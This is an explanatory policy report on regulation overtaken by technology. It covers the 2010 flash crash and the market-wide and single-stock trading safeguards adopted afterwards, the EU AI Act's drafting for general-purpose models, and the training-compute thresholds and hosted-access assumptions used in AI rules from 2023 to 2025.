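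A separate crisis then followed in individual stocks. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop after unusual price moves, so that staff could check whether the data were wrong or the firm was taking too much risk. Each pause was prudent for the firm, but together the pauses removed a large share of the buyers. Some firms went back to trading by hand and could keep up with only a few stocks. Brokers that normally filled small investors' orders in-house instead sent most of them to the exchanges, where few buyers remained.

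Many of these were stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell at any available price once a share falls to a set level. With no genuine buyers left in some stocks, the orders reached the stub quotes. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent, and some buyers paid $100,000 a share for other stocks. The CFTC and SEC counted about 3.6 million shares sold between 2:40 and 3:00 at 90% or more below their 2:40 price. The sellers received about $558,000, or 16 cents a share.

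By 3:00 most prices were back to normal. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. They chose this cut-off after the event, so an investor who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price had to bear the loss. The futures market cancelled no E-Mini trades. Its stop-loss orders carried a minimum price, so they could not execute at a penny.

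### Why the market-wide halts did not trigger

The Dow's low was 9,872.57, about 995 points or 9.2% below the previous day's close. The rules required the following halts that day.

| Fall in the Dow | Before 1:00 p.m. | 1:00 to 2:00 | 2:00 to 2:30 | After 2:30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | 2 hours | 1 hour | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |
| 30% | Rest of the day | Rest of the day | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

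The Dow came close to the 10% trigger, but reaching it would not have stopped trading, because the steepest fall began after 2:30. By then, only a 20% fall, or roughly 2,170 points, would have done so. The late-afternoon exemption was a sensible response to the early close of 1997. It was based on the idea that trading would soon stop anyway at the close, but a nearby close offers little protection when prices can fall 5% in five minutes.

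The NYSE had its own safeguard, the liquidity replenishment point. If a stock last traded at $20 and its limit was a 40-cent move, an order that would have pushed the price to $19.60 switched the stock from automatic trading to a manual auction. The designated market maker then looked for more buyers. This often took a fraction of a second, but it could take a minute or more in a volatile market.

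Other exchanges could keep trading while the NYSE was in this slow mode. The NYSE marked its quote as no longer firm, and the quote dropped out of the national best price. Rule 611 did not protect that quote, so brokers could send orders to venues that were still trading, some of which had few buyers. A CME Group paper examined three stocks that the NYSE had slowed: Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture. Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15, more than a minute and a half after the futures pause had ended. Accenture traded at one cent about 40 seconds later.

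CME had a reason to draw attention to the stock exchanges, since the staff report traced the start of the crash to CME's market, but the time and price CME gave for Procter & Gamble match the official ones. The CFTC and SEC staff recorded two views of the slow-downs. Some people thought the slow-downs had driven orders to weaker venues and made the falls worse, while others thought they had given NYSE buyers time to gather and absorb some of the selling. Both effects probably occurred, and the timing alone can't show which was larger. A single exchange that stops trading can protect the orders on its own book, but it can't give traders across the whole market time to think.

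CME's pause worked partly because the E-Mini traded in one place. The exchange had first developed the pause for thinly traded contracts at night, when the trading floors were closed. But it responded to a dangerous build-up of orders regardless of the hour or who was trading, so it still worked in conditions its designers had not anticipated.

### The dispute over high-frequency traders

The fund company's selling program, which the staff report treated as a leading cause of the crash, can't fully explain it. The program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the rest as prices hit bottom and then rose. Two other sales at least as large had taken place in the previous twelve months, one by the same company. Thin trading, the design of the program and the reactions of other traders all mattered. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with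 placing large deceptive orders in the E-Mini market, including on the day of the crash.

The best evidence on high-frequency traders comes from records that identify the account behind each E-Mini trade. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by how they responded to the heavy selling. In the later journal version, also titled *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared 6 May with the three days before it and instead emphasized their finding that the most active of these traders did not change how they traded when prices fell.

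These findings are compatible, because a firm that always sells quickly after building up a small position can deepen a crash without doing anything unusual. On 6 May the high-frequency traders' combined holdings peaked at about 3,300 contracts, in line with their normal ceiling of 3,000 to 4,000. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors increasing theirs bought. The high-frequency traders could have held about a ninth of that gap, and only for a few minutes.

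This matters more for the design of rules than the question of blame does. Specialists had an affirmative obligation to behave differently in bad conditions. Regulators had come to depend on firms that supplied plenty of quotes in good conditions but had no such duty. Heavy trading also made the market look deeper than it was, so volume was a poor proxy for willing buyers, both for the selling program and for anyone who used it to judge the market's health.

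### Repairs after the crash

Regulators first made trading pauses apply across exchanges. Two weeks after the crash, SEC chair Mary Schapiro testified that the agency was working with exchanges on a rule to pause trading when a single stock moved too far. The SEC approved the first version on 10 June 2010 for stocks in the S&P 500, and in September extended it to about a thousand large companies and some exchange-traded funds (ETFs), whose shares trade like stocks. If a price moved 10% within five minutes, every American venue had to stop trading that security for five minutes, so traders could no longer avoid a pause by sending orders elsewhere. But the pause began only after bad trades had happened, so one mistaken order could stop trading in a healthy stock.

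In the same month the SEC approved clearer rules for cancelling trades, partly to keep buyers in the market. Firms had told the staff that they hesitated to buy on 6 May because an exchange might later cancel their purchases but not their offsetting sales.

In November 2010 the SEC approved a ban on stub quotes, which required market makers to keep their quotes within a set distance of the best national price, generally 8% for stocks covered by the new halts. The ban restored much of the requirement that exchanges had dropped three years earlier, this time with a numerical limit. It did not restore the specialist's duty to support a falling stock, because a market maker could lower its quotes as the price fell and still stay within 8% of it.

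The market access rule, also from November 2010, required the brokers through which trading firms reach an exchange to check orders automatically before they went out, for instance against credit limits and for obvious errors in price or size. The rule covered any order that passed through the broker, so the SEC did not need to decide which customers counted as high-frequency traders. It would not necessarily have stopped the fund company's sale, which was deliberate and consisted of many modest orders.

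A better design replaced the single-stock halts. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains that the agency approved a "limit up-limit down" system on 31 May 2012 to prevent trades outside a moving price band. The band is set around a reference price, normally the average price over the previous five minutes. For large stocks it usually extends 5% on either side, and it is wider near the open and close. A large stock with a reference price of $40 can usually trade between $38 and $42. If the price stays at one edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

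Procter & Gamble traded at about $62 at 2:40 on the day of the flash crash, so a band based on that price would have blocked any sale below about $58.60. A band can still move down as the reference price falls, because regulators wanted to stop sudden gaps in price without preventing a stock from losing value on bad news.

The SEC also approved new market-wide halts that day. Trading now stops when the S&P 500, a much broader index than the Dow, falls 7%, 13% or 20% from its previous close. A fall of 7% or 13% stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. On 6 May 2010 the main fund tracking the S&P 500 traded as much as 8.5% below its previous close, so the new rule would very probably have halted the market. It is less certain whether a 15-minute halt would have helped, since a five-second pause had been enough for the E-Mini.

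### The bands on 24 August 2015

The new bands faced their hardest test to that point on 24 August 2015, when American stocks opened sharply lower after falls in China and elsewhere. The bands triggered 1,278 trading halts, most of them in ETFs and similar products. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* assigned all 1,278 to 327 exchange-traded products, probably by mistake. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* reported that SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar cited an estimate of more than 1,000 halts in ETFs, about 85% of the day's total. That fits if the 1,278 includes ordinary stocks.

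ETFs were vulnerable because their value depends on other securities. A trader who knows the price of every share in a fund can buy the fund when it becomes too cheap, which normally keeps its price close to the value of those shares. That morning, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, nearly half of the securities that ETFs held did not start trading at the NYSE's open, because of safeguards against a market collapse. Traders could not value the funds reliably, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. But the price of a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, even though the shares it held were listed on Nasdaq, so late openings in New York were only part of the problem.

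The bands could also block trades at the correct price. When a security had no trade in its opening auction, the system used the midpoint between the first buying and selling quotes as its reference price. Suppose a fund was worth $50, but the first quotes were $30 to buy and $50 to sell. The midpoint would be $40, and even a band of 10% on either side would allow trades only between $36 and $44. The fund could not trade at $50, and attempts to return to that price could set off one halt after another.

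An analysis by the exchanges, described in an SEC paper, found that most halts affected securities without an opening trade, and that the midpoint often gave a skewed reference price. From July 2016 the exchanges used the previous day's closing price in these cases. They could make this change within a year because the halts left a detailed record and the plan allowed amendments.

The bands partly succeeded that day. They prevented another wave of sales at one cent, but they also stopped investors from buying underpriced funds, and a five-minute pause did little good while the underlying shares remained closed. The rule's designers had thought mainly about individual stocks. According to an NYSE paper, assets in American exchange-traded products had grown from $237 billion in 2004 to over $2 trillion in 2015. This weakness was visible before the SEC approved the bands, since ETFs had made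 up about 70% of the securities that fell 60% or more in the flash crash.

### The rule that changed the market

On 11 June 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 611. SEC chair Paul Atkins argued that the rule had encouraged "a proliferation of new trading venues, which in turn fragmented liquidity", as quoted in Markets Media's *SEC Moves Towards Tokenized Field of Dreams*. Atkins was not a neutral judge, since he had opposed the rule from its inception, as Gillison (2026) reported in *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*. His argument about trading venues is still persuasive, because Rule 611 obliged the market to take account of any exchange that displayed the best price.

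Regulation NMS is a weaker explanation for high-frequency trading itself. The E-Mini traded on a single exchange not covered by the regulation, yet high-frequency traders accounted for more than a third of its volume during the crash. Faster computers and electronic order books would have produced such firms anyway. In the stock market, Regulation NMS gave them many venues to link, penalized slow human quotes, and was one reason for relaxing market makers' duties. Regulators had updated the trading rules in 2005 but not the halts and quoting duties meant for the older market.

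Repealing Rule 611 could create a similar problem, because brokers, exchanges and other regulations have adapted to it over two decades. *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule* (Sidley, 2026) warns of significant consequences for other rules, market data and brokers' practices. *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026) reports that a senior SEC official expects the rule to end in the first quarter of 2027, with decisions on exchange fees and payments for market data at about the same time.

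## The EU AI Act meets general-purpose models, 2021 to 2024

The EU AI Act was still a bill when the business it covered changed, whereas the banking and trading rules were already in force when theirs did. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Act became law in the summer of 2024. Lawmakers therefore had time to rewrite it for a kind of product the original proposal barely considered.

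### A safety law for single-purpose products

The EU generally requires manufacturers of toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices to check their products against legal requirements before selling them, and national authorities monitor the market afterwards. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* extended this approach to AI. It banned a few practices, applied most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, and required little more than some disclosure for the rest.

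The bill based a system's risk tier on its intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A system was high-risk if it was intended as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its purpose appeared on a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, education and policing.

Two events could start the duties. "Placing on the market" meant first making a system available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. "Putting into service" meant supplying a system directly to a user for its first use, or starting to use one's own system, for its intended purpose. The provider had most of the duties and the user a few. Parliament later renamed the user the "deployer", the term used in the final Act.

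If a company sells software for ranking job applications and states that purpose in its sales material, the software is high-risk because hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Before the first sale, the company must check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, build in record-keeping and human oversight, and test accuracy and security. It assesses its own compliance and enters the product in an EU database. A bank that buys the software must follow the instructions and watch for problems. If the company later makes substantial changes, it must repeat the assessment.

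These duties suit such a company because it chose the purpose, trained the model and knows when it makes a sale. The Commission mentioned pre-trained models only as one of several components that a provider might buy. It asked suppliers of these components to cooperate "as appropriate" with the provider, but did so in a recital, an explanatory passage that creates no duties of its own.

### One model under many products

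ChatGPT could draft letters, write code and answer questions about almost anything, and OpenAI did not sell it for any one of these uses. On a strict reading of the 2021 proposal, it was not high-risk because it had no intended purpose on the list. OpenAI would have had to tell people that they were dealing with a machine, but it would not have had to do any of the testing or documentation required of the CV company.

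Now suppose the CV company stops training its own model and instead sends each application to a hosted general-purpose model with an instruction to rank it. The company is still the provider, since it sells the hiring product under its own name. It can still keep records, let recruiters overrule the ranking, and test the results on old applications. But it can't inspect the model's training data, and it may not know how the developer tested the model or when the developer will next change it.

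The developer may have thousands of business customers in the same position. Each one with a listed use would have to document the same model from the outside. Only the developer could fix a flaw in the model, but the proposal gave the developer almost no duties.

### From exemption to separate chapter

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, each amend the Commission's proposal and then negotiate a joint text. The duties of the hosted model's developer differed greatly between versions, but the CV company was responsible for its own product in all of them.

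| Version | Duties of the model's developer | Help for the CV company |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | No high-risk duties | Cooperation "as appropriate" |
| Council presidency, November 2021 | None, by express exemption | Cooperation "as appropriate" |
| Council, December 2022 | Adapted high-risk duties, unless the developer excludes all high-risk uses | Necessary information |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Separate duties for every foundation model | Documentation, and continuing cooperation for hosted models |
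| Joint draft, November 2023 | Evaluation, documentation and copyright duties for all, more for models with systemic risk | Documentation |
| Final Act, 2024 | Documentation and copyright duties for most, evaluation and risk management for models with systemic risk | Documentation |

Negotiators noticed the problem a year before ChatGPT. On 29 November 2021, Slovenia, then chairing the Council, circulated a partial rewrite, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It favoured developers because it treated a general-purpose system as having no intended purpose, so supplying one triggered no duties. Anyone who put the system to a listed use became the provider. This followed the proposal's logic, but it left the CV company with duties it could not fully meet.

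A year later, member states had reversed their approach. Their common position, published under the same title (Council of the EU, 2022), extended the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose. Wherever those requirements referred to a system's intended purpose, developers were to read "possible use" instead.

Taken literally, this would have subjected most language models to requirements written for hiring tools, exam-marking software and police systems all at once. The Council therefore told the Commission to adapt the requirements in further legislation within 18 months of the Act's entry into force. A developer could also avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it acted in good faith and lacked sufficient reason to expect misuse. A company offering a chatbot to the general public would have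 struggled to meet that condition honestly.

National ambassadors approved this text unanimously on 18 November 2022, twelve days before ChatGPT was released, and ministers adopted it on 6 December. The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) objected that regulating general-purpose AI contradicted the Act's risk-based approach. The objection has some merit, because the same model may rank job applicants in one product and suggest recipes in another. But the CV company still needs information that only the developer has.

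In June 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, the European Parliament voted to move the duties from the general-purpose system to the "foundation model" underneath it, a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks. Before release, developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, examine their data for bias, and write documentation that downstream firms could use. The duties would have applied whether the developer sold the model inside a product, published it for download or offered it as a service.

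Parliament also considered how hosted access differs from a one-time sale. Its draft would have required a developer offering a model through an API to cooperate with downstream firms for as long as the service lasted, unless the developer gave them enough information, or restricted the service enough, for them to comply without further help. Parliament justified developers' duties on the grounds that downstream firms lacked control over the model, which created an imbalance of power. This approach addressed the CV company's problem more directly than any other draft did.

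The last round of negotiations was about how much to demand of developers. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues report, in a collection of legal definitions published by Aspen Digital, that the Council preferred self-regulation through a code of conduct, fearing that binding rules would hold back young European firms, while the Commission proposed heavier duties only for the most capable models. On 28 November 2023 the Council of the EU (2023) circulated a compromise that combined these ideas with some of the duties Parliament had proposed.

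The compromise put a model in the upper tier, for "systemic risk", if it had unusually advanced capabilities or wide reach. The drafters presumed advanced capabilities above 10^26 FLOP of training compute, and wide reach at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The user count was fitted to the business model of selling hosted access, in which a company has registered customers to count. A developer that publishes its model for download may not know how many businesses use it.

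### The chapter that became law

Negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) entered into force the following August. It has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, defined as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how they reach the market. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, so it may not cover some models that a company keeps internal.

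Every developer covered by the chapter must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also keep technical documentation and give downstream firms the information they need, although the Act relaxes these two duties for many open-source models. Developers of models with systemic risk, open-source or not, must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect their models against theft and attack.

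A model enters the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP of compute. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission put the cost of training with that much compute at tens of millions of euros and noted that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

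The Act's training compute threshold was ten times lower than the joint draft's, so more models would cross it. Lawmakers also made the lower tier lighter, perhaps in exchange, by dropping the joint draft's requirement that every developer evaluate its model. The number of business users remained only as one factor in the Commission's own decisions. How well training compute tracks danger is disputed, but the Act does not rely entirely on compute, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

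### Why the Act needed a code of practice

EU product laws usually set general requirements and leave the technical details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write. Firms that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the law. No standard existed for general-purpose models, and writing one would have been difficult. Parliament acknowledged in 2023 that expertise in assessing these models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still under development.

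The joint draft of November 2023 filled this gap with codes of practice. The Commission would encourage developers and national authorities to help write a code, and a developer could then show compliance by following it. This let lawmakers finish the Act without settling technical questions they could not yet answer, and gave governments that preferred self-regulation part of what they wanted. Under the final Act, developers can rely on an approved code until a harmonised standard is available. Those that do not must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

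Legislators left part of the Act's substance to the code, a voluntary document. Under the Act, a risk counts as systemic only if it comes specifically from what the most advanced models can do. According to Lenhart and colleagues, people involved in drafting the code disputed whether this included harms such as discrimination, which much older and simpler systems also cause. The answer affects what a developer must test for.

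Providers also had little time to prepare. The Act called for a code by 2 May 2025, but the Commission did not publish it until July. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission adopted its guidelines on the scope of the duties on 18 July, fifteen days before the duties began on 2 August.

### Failure on first contact, or a timely repair

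In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht uses the Act as a warning against passing comprehensive AI laws too early. In Leicht's account, lawmakers twice wrote rules for the technology of the day, first for deployed systems and then, in a last-minute provision, for general-purpose models. The technology then changed again as developers began to rely more on computation after training.

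The drafting history supports much of this criticism. The Commission called its proposal "future-proof in its fundamental regulatory choices", but seven months later the Council's presidency concluded that the central concept, intended purpose, did not apply to general-purpose systems. The proposal's mechanism for keeping up with technology could not fix this, because it only allowed the Commission to add new high-risk uses within areas already on the list, and a general-purpose model is not itself a use.

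Only some of the rules for general-purpose models were "last-minute". The compute threshold and the code of practice appeared in the final weeks of negotiation, but member states had agreed on duties for general-purpose developers before ChatGPT was released, and Parliament had written its own detailed set five months before the joint draft. Lawmakers already knew about the problem, but ChatGPT made it urgent and probably helped to move the duties from systems to models.

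In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find the revised Act poorly suited to agents, but they consider its overall approach "arguably appropriate" for traditional AI and even for generative AI. They note that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The CV company therefore does not yet have to meet the requirements the Commission designed for firms like it, while the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025.

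On balance, the legislative process adapted reasonably well, but the Act's original design did not. The adaptation also depended on lucky timing. If the EU had finished the Act in 2022, it might have enacted the Slovenian exemption or the Council's substitution of "possible use", and it would then have needed an amending law to create the current chapter on general-purpose models.

Some of the original mismatch remains, because lawmakers added rules for models but kept intended purpose as the test for systems. Lenhart and colleagues cite Boine and Rolnick's example of a schoolteacher who uses a general-purpose language model to evaluate students. Because this use gives the system a high-risk purpose, the teacher or the school may become its provider, with duties to manage risks and document a system they did not build. Shifting all those duties to the developer would not solve the problem,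 since no developer can foresee every high-risk use of a general-purpose model.

The Commission can now change the compute threshold and revise its guidelines without a new law. But it would need approval from Parliament and the Council to change the definition of a general-purpose model or the rule that ties a developer's duties to placing the model on the market.

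## Rules built on large training runs and hosted access, 2023 to 2025

American and European rules of this period relied on two assumptions about how companies build and supply AI. One was that a model's abilities come mainly from a single very large training run, so governments could find the most dangerous models by measuring the computation used to train them. The other was that developers keep their models on their own servers and can therefore check accounts, keep logs and cut off customers. Both assumptions described the leading American companies well in 2023 but were less reliable by early 2025.

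### Why regulators counted training compute

Regulators wanted to identify models that might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, preferably before anyone could use them. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but its developer can estimate how much compute the training will take. Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that companies make this estimate carefully for their own budgets. A cloud provider can also check the amount from how its chips are used, without learning anything about the model's design or data.

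A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because compute is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting chips costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) and $70 million for one of 10^26. These figures assume a rental price they call optimistic and exclude the cost of staff and earlier experiments.

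These conveniences would be of little use if compute did not track ability. Researchers had found that a model's prediction errors fall along regular curves, called "scaling laws", as developers add compute, data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Still, a developer who used the same methods with less compute would generally get a weaker model, which made the measure hard to cheat.

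Compute is an indirect proxy for risk, which is what regulators care about. More compute tends to mean fewer errors, fewer errors tend to mean more ability, and more ability tends to mean more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these links is perfect. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that legal definitions built on layers of proxies are especially likely to drift from their purpose.

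Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops, warned early on that new methods might use less compute or use it differently. They also expected developers to account for compute creatively if strict duties depended on it. They compared this to the rule that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many customers to split large sums into smaller ones.

### How to count to 10^25

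For a large language model of the usual design, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

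The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula in an annex. Developers can instead multiply the number of chips by the hours of use, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% with either method. In one of its examples, a model has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and the formula gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

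| Rule | Threshold | Compute that counts | Consequence of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Compute used to train the model | Reports to the government on training plans, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 FLOP | All activities meant to improve the model before deployment | Presumption of systemic risk | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
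| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 operations | The original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Published transparency reports, with more duties for developers above $500 million in revenue | In force |

The executive order also covered computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size running at full speed could reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days, so officials would have learned where a large training run was possible as well as where one had taken place. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term.

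The rules for counting compute matter almost as much as the thresholds. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) confirms that SB 53 includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. The European Commission also counts the compute a developer uses to generate private training data with an AI model. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission does not count compute used for safety tests or failed experiments.

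A model's training compute total also excludes the compute used to train a "parent" model for distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another. A small model can therefore acquire some of a large model's ability without counting the compute used to train the large one.

Regulators also depend on developers to count their training compute honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical check on the reported figures. Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud providers could supply such a check, but so far this advantage of compute thresholds is mainly theoretical.

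### Compute spent on the answer

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem in a long intermediate text before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1's score on a difficult mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model tries many solutions and the developer's software rewards the good ones. The score also rose when the finished model computed for longer on each question. The computation a model uses to answer questions after training is called inference compute.

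Consider a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 63% of the EU threshold and about 6% of California's. The model therefore falls in the EU AI Act's lower tier unless the Commission decides otherwise.

A customer now gives the model one very hard problem and lets it generate 10 million tokens, about as much text as 75 full-length books, trying out approaches and checking them against each other. Running a finished model takes only the first two operations per parameter for each token, since nothing needs adjusting:

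2 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP

The estimate leaves out some extra work that long texts require. None of this compute counts towards a training threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU and American thresholds with Britain's emerging voluntary approach and found that none imposes a duty on inference.

Adding inference compute to the total would not help, because the amount is so small. The customer would have to ask about 4.5 million such questions to match the model's training compute. But this answer used 10,000 times as much compute as an ordinary 1,000-token reply, which can be enough to solve some problems the model would otherwise fail.

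The treatment of these 10 million tokens also depends on their use. If the developer had generated them as private training data for its next model, the European Commission would count every operation used to generate them.

### Two forecasts and the record since

Ord (2025), in the GovAI technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, examines how far inference can replace training. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times more inference compute improves results about as much as three to ten times more pre-training, the main training run on general text. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10^27, or 1,000 times more training compute. This fits the cited range, in which four tenfold increases in inference would be worth 81 to 10,000 times more pre-training.

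At the same rates, the 70-billion-parameter model would need roughly 16 to 330 times more inference per answer to perform like a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Companies have shown that much larger increases are possible. According to Ord, OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more compute than the company's smallest reasoning model. But the rates are rough, and extra inference helps most with problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The gains also often level off after a few tenfold increases, and Ord notes that getting past that point takes substantial research.

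Developers can also use heavy inference during training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, the Go program from Google's DeepMind. It played against itself while searching through thousands of possible continuations, and DeepMind trained it to predict the moves the search found. The improved program then searched better, and the cycle repeated. By the end, it played at a professional level without any search. Ord did not know whether this would work for language models and counted the lack of public successes as a reason for doubt.

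Compute thresholds handle this second route fairly well, because inference during training counts as training compute. Ord's concern here is the EU trigger, which is placing a model on the market. A company could go through many rounds of this process before then without anyone outside knowing how capable its best model has become.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) makes a broader and more speculative argument. The world's stock of usable text was perhaps 300 trillion tokens, leading models already used around 15 trillion, and the press was reporting disappointing results from the newest large runs. If bigger runs stopped producing better models, Caputo expected more companies to catch up with the leaders and then look for advances in different directions. Regulators would then lose both a convenient numerical threshold and the short list of companies that allowed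 a small office to monitor the whole field.

Caputo suggested counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. Cloud providers would report any customer, except trusted parties, whose inference on a model exceeded its training compute by some margin. This would be hard to do well because total inference depends mostly on how many queries are run. With the 70-billion-parameter model, a business answering routine customer queries could pass the limit through volume alone, while a customer with one hard and possibly dangerous problem would stay millions of times below it.

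A limit on each task would be better targeted, but the provider would have to group a customer's requests and work out their purpose. Caputo concedes that even the simpler scheme would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs.

The strongest version of Caputo's forecast has not come true. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI and finds that the largest training runs were still growing exponentially in August 2026. Recent estimates are uncertain. The chart also gives only one total per model, so it cannot show how much of the growth came from pre-training versus reinforcement learning.

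As a result, the EU threshold now covers more models than its drafters probably expected. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler could name one model with an officially reported figure above 10^25 FLOP and a few more with estimates above it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a fixed threshold gradually covers more models that no longer meet that definition.

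A compute threshold can also miss capable models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could use about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to match a model that once took 10^26. That is the same amount as the 70-billion-parameter model used, and it is below the EU threshold. Inference scaling adds to this effect but did not create it.

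Ord's more cautious forecast has held up better. He expected thresholds to become less accurate but still useful, since the largest models also benefit from extra inference. The change is mostly drift rather than arbitrage, because OpenAI had good reason to build o1 whether or not any law counted inference compute.

### Models that leave the server

Many safeguards for hosted models depend on the developer's control of the server. The developer can ask who a customer is, save the exchanges, block dangerous requests, and close an account after misuse. If it discovers a flaw, it can change the model for everyone at once. Ansari reviewed twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use and found that commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them.

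That readiness assumes a cooperative company running the model and a user of limited skill. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it without the developer's logs or account checks, and can fine-tune it to remove its refusals. Controls outside the model may still apply if the user rents a server from a firm that enforces them, but the developer no longer decides whether they do.

The US government relied on the distinction between hosted and downloadable models in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips. It also restricted exports of the weights, or trained parameters, of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and barred their export to American adversaries. It placed no such control on open weights, so an American company that could not send its best closed model to a customer in Beijing could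 still publish the weights for anyone to download.

The exemption made some sense. Few companies with a leading model would give up the commercial value of keeping its weights secret merely to avoid an export licence, and researchers and small firms benefit from open models. The exemption carried little risk as long as the models that companies chose to publish were well behind the ones they kept secret. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before most of its requirements were due to apply, so there is no record of how the controls would have worked.

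DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after the US government announced the rule, and let anyone download the weights. OpenAI had announced o1 only four months earlier, and Caputo took R1 as evidence of how hard it is to stop outsiders from working out and copying an advance. Epoch AI described R1 as closing in on American models that were only months old.

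R1 was outside the diffusion rule both because the rule controlled exports from the United States and because it exempted open weights. R1 also appears to have been well below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, R1's base model, gives 14.8 trillion training tokens and about 37 billion parameters in use for each token. The formula yields about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 added to this total, but it would have had to triple it to reach the EU threshold.

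DeepSeek also used R1's answers to fine-tune smaller open models, including a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Under guidelines the European Commission published six months later, the compute used to train R1 would not count towards the smaller model's total.

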